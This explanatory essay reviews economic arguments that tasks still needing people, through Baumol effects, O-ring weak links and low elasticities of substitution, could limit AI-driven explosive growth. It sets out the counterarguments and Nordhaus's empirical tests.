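# Rebuttals to the weak-link and Baumol objections to explosive growth from AI

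## Why tasks that still need people may hold back growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence to make the world economy grow explosively. Many growth economists doubt it. They argue mainly that as long as some essential tasks still need people, those tasks will limit total output, however well and cheaply machines do the rest. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

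In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

### Explosive growth

Explosive growth means that world output grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30%, the world economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also require output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

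The case for explosive growth from AI starts from a difference between machines and workers. An economy can save part of its output, build more machines with it, and so produce more output to save from. It can't add workers this way, so as machines accumulate around a fixed workforce, each new one adds less than the last. AI that could do a worker's job would lift this limit, because reinvested output would then add labor as well as machines.

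Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate that an economy that saves a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year if technology stood still and about $15,000 of computing hardware did the work of one person. The feedback is even stronger in models where research raises productivity, because a larger AI workforce also produces more ideas. Both results depend on AI being able to substitute for human labor across most or all of the economy.

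### Baumol's cost disease and Kremer's O-rings

The oldest version of the objection comes from the economist William Baumol, who considered an economy where productivity rises quickly in some activities and slowly in others in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). The standard illustration is a string quartet, which needs as many players and as many minutes to perform a piece as it ever did, while output per factory worker keeps rising. Resilience's *Baumol's cost disease, productivity and the future of growth* (2017) explains that the players' wages have to rise anyway, because people would otherwise leave music for better-paid work. Since the players earn more but don't produce more music, concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods.

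If people want both things and will not readily give up one for the other, they spend a growing share of their money on the one that has become more expensive. Overall growth is the average of growth in each activity, weighted by its share of spending, so it slows as spending shifts toward the activity whose productivity grows more slowly. Suppose factory productivity rises by 4% a year, the quartet's does not rise at all, and each takes half of spending. The economy grows by 2%. Once the factory's share has fallen to a fifth, the economy grows by only 0.8%. This is the Baumol effect, also known as the cost disease. Farming, for example, became vastly more productive, and its share of the economy fell toward zero.

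Michael Kremer's O-ring model arrives at bottlenecks from another direction, the quality of work inside a single firm. The name refers to the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a craft with thousands of other components. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, supposed that a product requires n tasks. Each worker has a skill q between 0 and 1, the fraction of the product's full value that on average survives that worker's performance. Expected output is then

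output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α governs how much capital contributes, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone performs perfectly. Because the skills multiply, small flaws compound: ten tasks done at 0.95 leave only 60% of the product's value. And if nine workers are perfect while the tenth manages 0.5, the firm loses half the value, with nothing the other nine can do about it. Kremer also ruled out making up for quality with quantity within one production chain. Two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

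Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, later extended the idea of weak links from the firm to the whole economy. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* points out that industries buy many inputs from one another, so a problem in one industry spreads to others. In the paper's model, such links help produce 50-fold differences in income between countries.

Kremer's model can't be applied directly to AI because its ceiling depends on q never exceeding 1. If the quantities being multiplied could grow without limit, enough of one would compensate for a shortage of another, and the ceiling would disappear. A model of automation has to allow machine output to grow without limit, so it needs a different formula to represent a bottleneck.

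### Substitutes, complements and the CES function

That formula is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. It combines the amounts done of each task, X₁, X₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on reflect how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. Tasks are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The substitution parameter ρ expresses the same property and is negative when tasks are complements.

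Take two tasks of equal weight, with one unit of each, and let σ be 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/X₁ + ½ × 1/X₂)

Output starts at 1. Ten times as much of the first task raises it to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and an infinite amount raises it to 2. The negative power turns a huge quantity into a tiny term, so the abundant task drops out of the sum and the scarce one alone determines the total.

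Output has a ceiling only if σ is below 1. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which a hundredfold increase in the first task raises output tenfold and output has no upper limit. Above 1, the economy could produce output without the scarce task.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used this function to apply Baumol's argument to AI. They treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In their model, labor performs each task until it is automated, and then capital can perform it instead. When σ is below 1, automating more tasks raises the capital share (the fraction of national income paid to owners of capital), while capital accumulation lowers it. As capital accumulates, the output of the automated tasks becomes plentiful and cheap, and its share of spending falls.

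In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so machines eventually do almost everything. Yet capital's share of national income settles at around one third. Workers still earn about two thirds for a shrinking set of tasks, because those tasks are both essential and expensive. Aghion and colleagues conclude more generally that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

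They applied the same reasoning to research. If machines take over some research tasks but not all, human researchers become the scarce input. A one-time increase in automation then raises the level of output but has no lasting effect on the growth rate, at least in the usual case where existing ideas give only limited help in finding new ones. If machines perform every task in producing goods, however, the growth rate keeps rising as technology improves, and if they perform every task in producing ideas, income in the model becomes infinite in finite time. So even the economists who brought the bottleneck argument to AI argued only that nearly complete automation does not produce explosive growth when σ is below 1, and did not rule out such growth altogether.

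### What infinite automation would add

Computers are a common example. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the most explicit calculation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume that machines and workers are perfect substitutes within any one task, but that the tasks themselves are complements. They set σ at 0.3, citing the falling share of income that goes to computers and estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labor. They then calculate how much richer the economy would be if machines performed some group of tasks infinitely well.

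The answer takes only a few steps. Let s be the group's share of total costs today. In a competitive market, each group's cost share equals its term in the CES sum divided by the whole sum. When output of the automated group becomes infinite, its term falls to zero, and a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Raising that fraction to the power 1/ρ gives the ratio of new output to old:

gain factor = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

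Software accounts for about 2% of US output. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by 0.9%. For a far larger case, Jones and Tonetti consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labor receives about two thirds of national income, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. The gain factor is 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or a rise of about 19%. (The draft of March 2026 prints 18%.)

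| Tasks that machines perform infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all labor income (s = 1/3) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by only 19%. That equals about nine years of ordinary American growth, and it comes only once. Even if the whole gain arrived within a single year, growth that year would fall short of the 30% threshold. The gain depends heavily on σ. In the table, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 turns this modest gain into more than a tripling of output, while a lower σ makes the gain smaller. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports that Jones's essay gives the same 19% for AI that replaces half of all inputs, a result the formula yields at σ = 0.2.

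The calculation also holds every other input fixed, so it leaves out reallocation, the movement of workers and other inputs toward the remaining tasks. It assumes that when machines take over cognitive work, the people who did it do not move into nursing or construction, and nobody invests the extra output in new equipment. Jones and Tonetti present the exercise as a warm-up to their full model, in which inputs do move and growth feeds back into research.

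Jones and Tonetti also find that weak links limited past growth. If machines had kept improving at their actual pace after 1950 but had taken over no further tasks, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional capital and labor do not explain. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the remaining tasks soon hold back growth. The exact percentage should be treated with some caution, because it drops to 57% if σ is 0.1, and because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks had been automated and when.

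### If some tasks always need people

The objection is most severe in its long-run form. Suppose the unautomated share, f, which is the fraction of tasks that still need human labor, never falls below 5%. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making machines infinitely productive at the other 95% multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. After this large one-time gain, further automation can't raise output, and growth in output per person eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at the last 5% of tasks.

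People improve slowly at the tasks they do. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a college graduate today would be at writing essays or inverting matrices, without a computer, than a graduate of 1950. They answer that the difference is probably small, and their simulations assume that people improve by half a percent a year. On this view, an economy with almost unlimited machine power could end up growing more slowly than the American economy does now. They suggest that the tasks people might keep for at least several decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused dementia patient overnight.

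In the same model, however, growth explodes if machines take over every task within a finite time. If the unautomated share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, Jones and Tonetti find that growth may explode or stay finite, depending on the details.

Defenders of explosive growth have three replies. First, they argue that AI and robots will take over the remaining tasks too, so no human bottleneck will last. Second, they argue that firms and consumers will reorganize production, by moving freed workers into the remaining tasks or by finding ways to rely less on those tasks. Third, they argue that σ is not fixed, and that tasks which complement each other today may become easier to substitute.

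## Theory: whether bottleneck tasks can be automated or worked around

### Moving workers to the tasks that remain

Jones and Tonetti's estimate of a 19% gain from infinitely productive cognitive work leaves out the movement of workers to other tasks. Most displaced workers would look for other jobs, and the remaining jobs would be in the tasks that hold output back.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what happens if everything moves. Suppose an economy has a stock of inputs, I, which it can divide among its tasks however it likes. The tasks are complements and equally important, so it does best to spread the inputs evenly, and output is A × I, where A is productivity. Now machines take over all but a fraction f of the tasks and perform them in unlimited amounts. The automated tasks drop out of the CES sum, as before. The economy can then put its whole stock of inputs into the remaining tasks,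 and each of them gets I/f:

Y = A × (f × (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A × I × f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Dividing by the old output and replacing ρ with (σ − 1)/σ gives

gain factor = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

If people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold.

The exponent in the fixed-input formula was σ/(1 − σ), which is smaller by 1. Reallocation therefore multiplies the earlier gain by 1/f, the factor by which inputs to each remaining task increase. This factor is modest when machines take over a third of the economy and very large when they take over nearly all of it.

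| Machines take over (σ = 0.3) | Inputs stay where they are | Inputs move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the economy | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |

Even the 72-fold gain is a one-time increase in the level of output, so it produces explosive growth only if it comes quickly. At 30% a year, output takes about 16 years to grow 72-fold. If the same gain took 50 years, growth would average 9% a year.

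Jones and Tonetti do not dispute the mechanism. In their full model, too, labor becomes more productive as it concentrates on fewer tasks. But they estimate that machines already performed 81% of the tasks in American private business by 2023, so people start with 19% of tasks rather than all of them. Going from 19% to 5% concentrates labor about fourfold rather than twentyfold, and at σ = 0.3 that raises output about 7-fold instead of 72-fold. The 72-fold figure requires the last 5% to mean 5% of the tasks people do today.

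The formula also assumes that both labor and capital can move to other tasks. If all the displaced office workers find other work but capital stays where it is, automating a third of the economy raises output about 1.5-fold instead of 1.8-fold. The formula also assumes that displaced workers are as productive in their new jobs as the people already doing them, for example that an accountant can wire a house as well as an electrician.

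Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their others, partly because it assumes that machines can produce infinite output. If machines only ever added nine times the human input to a task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labor force. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, last revised in 2025) estimates that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million, but that this number doubles roughly every ten months. At that pace, machine workers would outnumber American workers ten to one in about six years. Both estimates assume software as efficient as the human brain, and neither counts the cost of robot bodies.

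The value of f is also unknown. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that nothing in the argument itself implies that f is below 25%, and that the gain may take too long.

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, disagreed with Besiroglu about what history implies here. Clancy pointed out that displaced dockworkers, assembly workers and human computers did move to other tasks, yet growth stayed at about 2%. In his sketch of how this could happen, machines take over 1% of research tasks a year, and the researchers they free add about 1% to the effort on each remaining task. If discoveries also become 1% harder to make each year, the two effects cancel out and growth is steady. Reallocation therefore does support growth, but it has done so all along, so growth will accelerate only if automation does.

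### Why growth would come late

In the reallocation formula, each halving of the share of tasks that people do multiplies output by the same factor, about 2.7 when σ is 0.3. Cutting that share from 2% to 1% therefore multiplies output by as much as cutting it from 100% to 50%. When few tasks remain, nearly all labor is working on them and they limit output in the rest of the economy, so automating even one frees a large part of the workforce for the others.

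If machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year and σ is 0.3, the formula gives growth of 1.4% in the first year and 2.9% once half the tasks are automated. The economy grows by 16% in the year when people's share of the tasks falls from 10% to 9%, and by 38% in the year when it falls from 5% to 4%. Erdil and Besiroglu find the same pattern when they fix the total gain from full automation at 100-fold, with more of the gain coming at the very end when σ is lower. Besiroglu concludes that strong complementarity would delay explosive growth rather than block it. Jones agrees that the large gains won't come until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

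This late burst depends on machines taking over a constant number of tasks each year. If they instead take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks, there is no burst, because the unautomated share shrinks at a steady rate and never reaches zero. Jones and Tonetti estimate that fraction at about 1.7% a year for American private business since 1950. At σ = 0.3, that produces growth of about 2.4% a year, close to the actual rate. Defenders of explosive growth therefore need a reason to expect AI to change this pattern.

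Besiroglu argues that past automation needed engineers to design each new machine, whereas companies can extend AI to many tasks at once by buying more computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation. A much longer gap could change the result, because a 10,000-fold gain spread evenly over 80 years averages only 12% a year.

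*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) offers another reason. In its model, data makes machines better at the tasks they already do, extends the range of tasks they can do, and never wears out. Growth in the model explodes in finite time even when tasks are strongly complementary and each extra piece of data adds much less than the last. During the transition, though, machines may quickly take over a few sectors while people still do most of the work in the wider economy.

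Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. The post predicts robots capable of general human work by around 2030. If this robotics forecast is right, most of the disagreement disappears, but growth models can't be used to determine whether it is.

### When a robot becomes worth buying

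Trammell and Korinek show that full automation may not even require better robots. In their model, capital can take the form of ordinary equipment or of robots that do a worker's job:

Y = A × (zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1 − α)

K is the stock of capital, L the number of human workers and A the level of technology. A fraction z of capital is equipment, and the rest is robots. The exponent α is equipment's share of income. θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace when used as robots, so replacing one worker takes 1/θ units of capital.

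At first there are no robots. One more unit of equipment adds αY/K to output, and one more worker adds (1 − α)Y/L. A unit of capital in robot form replaces θ workers, so it adds θ(1 − α)Y/L. Firms start to build robots when this exceeds αY/K, which happens once capital per worker passes the threshold

K/L = α/(θ(1 − α))

As technology improves, capital per worker and wages keep rising, while the price of a robot stays the same. So the economy eventually crosses the threshold even if θ never changes. From then on, robots and people are perfect substitutes at the margin. Output growth accelerates as long as technology keeps improving, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

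It can take a long time for robots to become worth buying. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, or about $424,000 per worker. With α at 0.3, a robot that could do everything a worker does would already be worth buying at any price below about $1 million. If it cost $10 million, capital per worker would first have to rise tenfold, which takes more than a century at 2% a year. Growth also wouldn't jump as soon as robots became worth buying, because they would only just pay for themselves at that point. The model is a good argument that a permanent human bottleneck is unlikely, but it provides little evidence about whether growth will be explosive in this century.

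It also treats labor as a single thing that a robot can replace at some finite price. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, allows for many kinds of work and skill. He calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or its value, does too. He assumes that AI can do every task with some finite amount of computation and that the supply of computation keeps growing. Under these assumptions, people can't remain the only ones doing a bottleneck task, because the task would become more valuable as everything else became plentiful, until it was worth using computation for it. Once machines have taken over all such tasks, output in his basic model grows at the same rate as computation.

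The argument depends mostly on the assumption of a finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model and finds that human labor persists if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. If computation has an upper limit, human labor persists even when the cost of automating such a task is finite but high. In *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect a slow transition. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that in many cases people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

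New tasks might also keep human labor necessary, since people now do many jobs that did not exist a century ago. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that matched all of these abilities could do the new tasks too.

Land and energy would still be scarce, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the economy could use roughly 100 times as much built-up land and 1,000 times as much energy as it does now. By their estimate, that is enough for explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less. Trammell and Korinek find that a fixed resource earning 5% of income would hold growth back, but full automation would still raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

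### Redesigning the work

Firms can also keep a task and change how they do it. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti treat these as new procedures for the same task, each of which raises productivity. Their model therefore includes some reorganization, but its list of tasks is fixed, so it leaves out redesigns that make a task unnecessary.

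The telephone exchange is a well-documented case of a company automating a human task. Operators, who connected calls by hand, once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the largest American firm for most of the twentieth century. Inventors had a mechanical switch by the 1880s. Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators the Elimination of a Job* (2024) notes that AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and did not finish phasing out its operators until 1978.

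*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines why this took so long. Nearly every other activity in the company depended on the operators, and automation began only after AT&T had adapted the business and the switches to each other. At first, mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that even a narrow task can be hard to automate if it interacts with many others. The case supports both sides, because the company did remove a step that its whole business had grown up around, but needed nearly a century to do it.

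Recent theory helps explain such delays. *Workflows and Automation* considers jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing them to stay good at the rest, but automating the remaining tasks adds more. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps that firms can regroup so that AI handles several consecutive steps. They also find evidence that AI is used less in jobs whose AI-suitable steps are scattered. Both papers imply that gains from automation can stay small for a while and then rise sharply, this time because of how firms organize work.

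Research can also aim at the bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes Jones and Tonetti for leaving this out. Their model has a single stock of ideas that improves productivity across all tasks, whereas real firms would have strong reasons to concentrate research on the few tasks that hold everything else back. Coey would also add digital workers as a separate input that grows with investment in AI. People and machines may also do bottleneck tasks together, in which case better machines would make the people more productive. He concedes that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to model, and he doesn't calculate how much faster growth would be.

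Clancy agrees that research follows profit but notes that it always has. Wages and research spending have both risen for a century, yet growth hasn't accelerated. Besiroglu replies that AI could change research itself. A company that now launches one rocket, watches it explode and redesigns it for the following year could launch dozens of designs at once. This would waste a lot of rockets, but a rich economy short of time could afford it. Simulations could also replace some tests. Clancy is right to consider these ideas plausible but speculative, because AI would have to work around many different delays and Besiroglu gives examples for only a few.

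### Tasks that stay human

Some tasks may stay with people however capable machines become. Computers play better chess than any human, yet spectators still pay to watch human champions. Restrepo doubts that such preferences are very strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Thompson and colleagues answer that sports audiences pay to watch human struggle. They add that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as healthcare, entertainment and education. If people still provide those services, f could grow.

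Restrepo replies that many such tasks are "supplementary", meaning that the economy can grow without limit while their quantity stays fixed. But in a CES function with σ below 1, every task is a bottleneck by his definition. The two sides are in effect guessing differently about whether people who already have almost everything else would give up ever more of it for one more live concert. If so, human performers limit growth; otherwise, concerts remain a small part of the economy.

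The law can reserve tasks for people too. Clancy lists licensed professions, planning permission and drug trials among "a billion little bottlenecks". Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to weaken because AI will be enormously valuable. They point out that England tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got them out anyway. But those laws tried to keep a technology from spreading abroad. A rule that a human doctor must sign each prescription is easier to enforce, and the doctors who benefit from it will defend it.

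Oversight may be the hardest bottleneck to automate or work around. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI systems' work is the ultimate weak link, so that even 1% of essential human oversight would prevent runaway growth. By the reallocation formula, though, an economy with f = 1% and σ = 0.3 could grow about 720-fold before reaching that limit, equivalent to about 25 years of growth at 30% a year. That would require nearly everyone to become a competent checker, and the estimate fails if the amount of checking needed grows with output.

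Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same formula to all human-only tasks. The last column is not in their table. It gives the longest period over which the gain in the σ = 0.33 column would average at least 30% a year.

| Tasks that stay human | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.33 | Longest period at σ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 5% | 64 million-fold | 36,000-fold | 89-fold | 17 years |
| f = 10% | 1 million-fold | 3,200-fold | 32-fold | 13 years |
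| f = 25% | 4,100-fold | 128-fold | 8-fold | 8 years |

They think f is probably 5% to 10% and σ about 0.7, which would make human-only tasks almost irrelevant to whether growth becomes explosive. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 is slightly below the lowest value in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that chip production or military power could grow explosively even if human tastes held back measured output.

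They draw different conclusions from f = 25% with σ = 1/3. When they discuss human preferences, they write that the resulting eightfold gain would be enough for explosive growth if it came in less than a decade. When they discuss AI systems that people can't trust without supervision, they call it "quite plausible" that the same values would block explosive growth. Timing may explain the difference, since an eightfold gain averages 30% a year over eight years, 23% over ten and 11% over twenty. If displaced workers can't do the remaining jobs, output only doubles.

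## Historical data: how substitutable inputs are, and Nordhaus's tests

Much of the disagreement so far depends on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is about 0.7, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If people keep a tenth of all tasks and all inputs move into them, the reallocation formula gives a 2,200-fold gain at 0.7 and a 27-fold gain at 0.3. National statistics don't record how much of each task an economy performs, so economists can't look σ up and have instead estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labor as a whole.

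### Estimates for capital and labor

Erdil and Besiroglu use Knoblach and colleagues' review of American studies, which puts this elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite three other sources. Gechert and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier studies and found a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) built up an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 from data on individual manufacturing plants. Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5 in American industry data.

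The last column below shows how much these differences would matter if tasks were exactly as substitutable as capital and labor.

| Estimate | Elasticity between capital and labor | Gain in output if people keep a tenth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 27-fold |
| Young | 0.4 to 0.5 | 46-fold to 100-fold |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5 to 0.7 | 100-fold to 2,200-fold |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45 to 0.87 | 66-fold to 49 million-fold |

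Every estimate is below 1, so capital and labor are complements. Beyond that, the data hardly constrain the gain. Differences in method explain much of the spread in the estimates. Gechert and colleagues pooled studies that reported 0.9 on average, and the figure fell to 0.3 only after they corrected for publication bias and questionable choices of method.

### Why σ between tasks may be lower still

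Jones and Tonetti argue that all these figures are upper bounds on σ. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms rely somewhat more on the tasks that machines already do, and σ determines how much more. Firms also shift some borderline tasks from people to machines. This second response can be large because machines and people are perfect substitutes within a single task. Estimates from real data combine both responses, so they should be higher than σ.

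The argument doesn't establish how far the estimates exceed σ. AT&T took decades to replace its operators, and if most automation is that slow, estimates based on short periods will miss it and come out close to σ. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is a judgment, since it equals the lowest estimate they cite rather than falling below it. But the argument still counts against Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.7, which would be ordinary for capital and labor but is high for tasks.

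In Erdil and Besiroglu's notation, σ = 0.3 means a ρ of about −2.3, slightly below the −2 at which they concede that human supervision of a quarter of tasks could block explosive growth. So if Jones and Tonetti are right about σ, the two papers disagree much more about how many tasks people will still do than about what that σ implies for growth.

Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of income that goes to computers. In American private business, this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share fell even though computers became far more powerful, as the CES formula predicts when tasks are complements.

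The decline in computers' share is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it can't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7. Falling prices pushed the share down, but computers were also taking over new tasks throughout the period, which pushed it up. The statistics were published in 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data centers.

### Whether the elasticity can change

Defenders of explosive growth reply that existing estimates describe past technology. The task model partly supports them. Jones and Tonetti show that when firms can choose which tasks to automate, the elasticity between capital and labor exceeds σ. The gap is largest when machines are nearly competitive with people at many tasks, because a small fall in the price of machines then shifts a lot of work to them.

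At the extreme, capital and labor become perfect substitutes while tasks remain strong complements. A hospital can't replace nursing with accounting, but it could replace a nurse or an accountant with a robot that did every job as well as a person. Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI by a shift of this kind, in which capital becomes a much better substitute for labor.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, reviewed the American evidence and found that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor appears to be higher in recent years than in earlier ones. This finding assumes that capital's share of income correctly measures capital's contribution to output.

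Capital becomes a better substitute for labor because machines can do more tasks, so this reply depends on the same forecast about AI and robots as the claim that no task will stay human. It would be a separate argument if σ between tasks also rose, for instance because firms found ways to use less of the scarce tasks, but the estimates above provide no direct evidence of that.

### When a high estimate stops holding

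In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett estimated how much output would grow if AI increased remote work 1,000-fold. He used a language model to classify tasks and found that about 34% could be done remotely. To measure how well remote work substitutes for in-person work, he looked at American data since 2008, in which most of the variation comes from the pandemic. In his optimistic case, an elasticity of substitution of 10, output rises about 300-fold. In his pessimistic case, an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only 1.5-fold to 3-fold, depending on how many workers move to in-person tasks.

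The pandemic is a poor guide to how well remote work can substitute for in-person work. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so we can infer little from them about plumbing or surgery. Government stimulus also kept output up while people worked from home, which made remote work look like a better substitute than it was.

A deeper problem is that an elasticity describes small changes around the economy's current position and may not hold for a 1,000-fold change. Better data from the same period would not solve this. Suppose accounting firms need three hours of remote work and one hour of in-person work for each unit of output, while building firms need one remote hour and three in-person hours. Neither can change these proportions, but customers (implausibly) regard the two products as equivalent. With 34 remote hours and 66 in-person hours, the economy produces 25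 units.

As remote work becomes more plentiful, the economy shifts from building to accounting, and each extra remote hour raises output as much as an extra in-person hour would. Output stops growing at 66 units, 2.6 times its starting level, because by then every in-person hour is already in accounting. An economist who studied the economy before that point would conclude that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, and would predict that 1,000 times as much remote work raises output 340-fold.

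In real supply chains, many inputs must be combined in nearly fixed proportions. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in an influential model of how shocks spread between industries, set the elasticity of substitution at 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from, but at 0.001 between the materials and components that firms buy from one another. As long as every product needs some in-person work, an economy that can easily substitute one input for another can lose that ability as AI expands.

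Low estimates have a similar weakness. A σ of 0.3 describes how firms responded to moderate changes with the methods they knew, but AI might give the accounting firm a method that needs no in-person work. The historical data can't show which of these would happen.

### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus asked what else economists should observe if growth were about to take off, rather than projecting a single elasticity forward. He gave his answer in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which had circulated in drafts since 2015. He defined a singularity as ever-faster economic growth driven by improvements in computing and AI. In a draft, Nordhaus (2017) put the threshold at growth of 20% a year, below the 30% that defines explosive growth.

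His model has two inputs. One is information capital, K, such as computers and software, whose productivity A rises quickly. The other, L, combines everything else and is easiest to think of as labor:

Y = F(A × K, L)

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

Here h is the growth rate of A, n is the growth rate of L, and α is capital's share of income. The economy saves a constant fraction of its output and invests it in more capital. What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs:

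- **Below 1:** Capital's share falls toward zero, and output eventually grows no faster than labor. Income per person stops rising, however fast computers improve.
- **Exactly 1:** Capital's share stays constant, and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α). With a share of one third and computers improving by 10% a year, output per person grows by 5% a year.
- **Above 1:** Capital's share rises toward 100%. Output becomes proportional to A × K, so each machine produces more every year, and the economy reinvests part of the proceeds in more machines. The growth rate itself then keeps rising without limit.

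Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, a constant workforce and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". By year 80, wages are growing 200% a year because total income is growing so fast, even though workers receive a vanishing share of it.

Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could cause the acceleration by spending more on information goods. That could raise overall growth only to the growth rate of the information sector. But across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This is the Baumol effect, and Nordhaus estimates that it has reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The drag has been small so far because spending shares have barely moved.

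### The six tests

Nordhaus then listed six signs that a singularity driven by production would leave in American data. The 2021 article keeps the same six tests, but the findings and dates below come from the 2017 draft.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor | Above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative: peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | None |
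| Capital share | Rising | Positive: up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Negative: falling slowly since 1960 | None |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but slow | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | Rising | Negative | None |

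Nordhaus got the two dates by extending past trends until they reached 80%, the capital share at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. The last test addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss much of what computers contribute. If that were true, industries that use computers would show unexplained productivity gains, but Nordhaus found no broad pattern of such gains.

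Slow productivity growth is the clearest of these results, since a singularity would bring fast growth. The elasticity result looks worse for a singularity now than it did in 2017, because the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are all well below 1. The rise in the capital share is harder to interpret, since part of it may reflect housing or measurement errors. Information capital's share grew mainly through intellectual property such as software, while the share of computers and other information equipment had recently declined.

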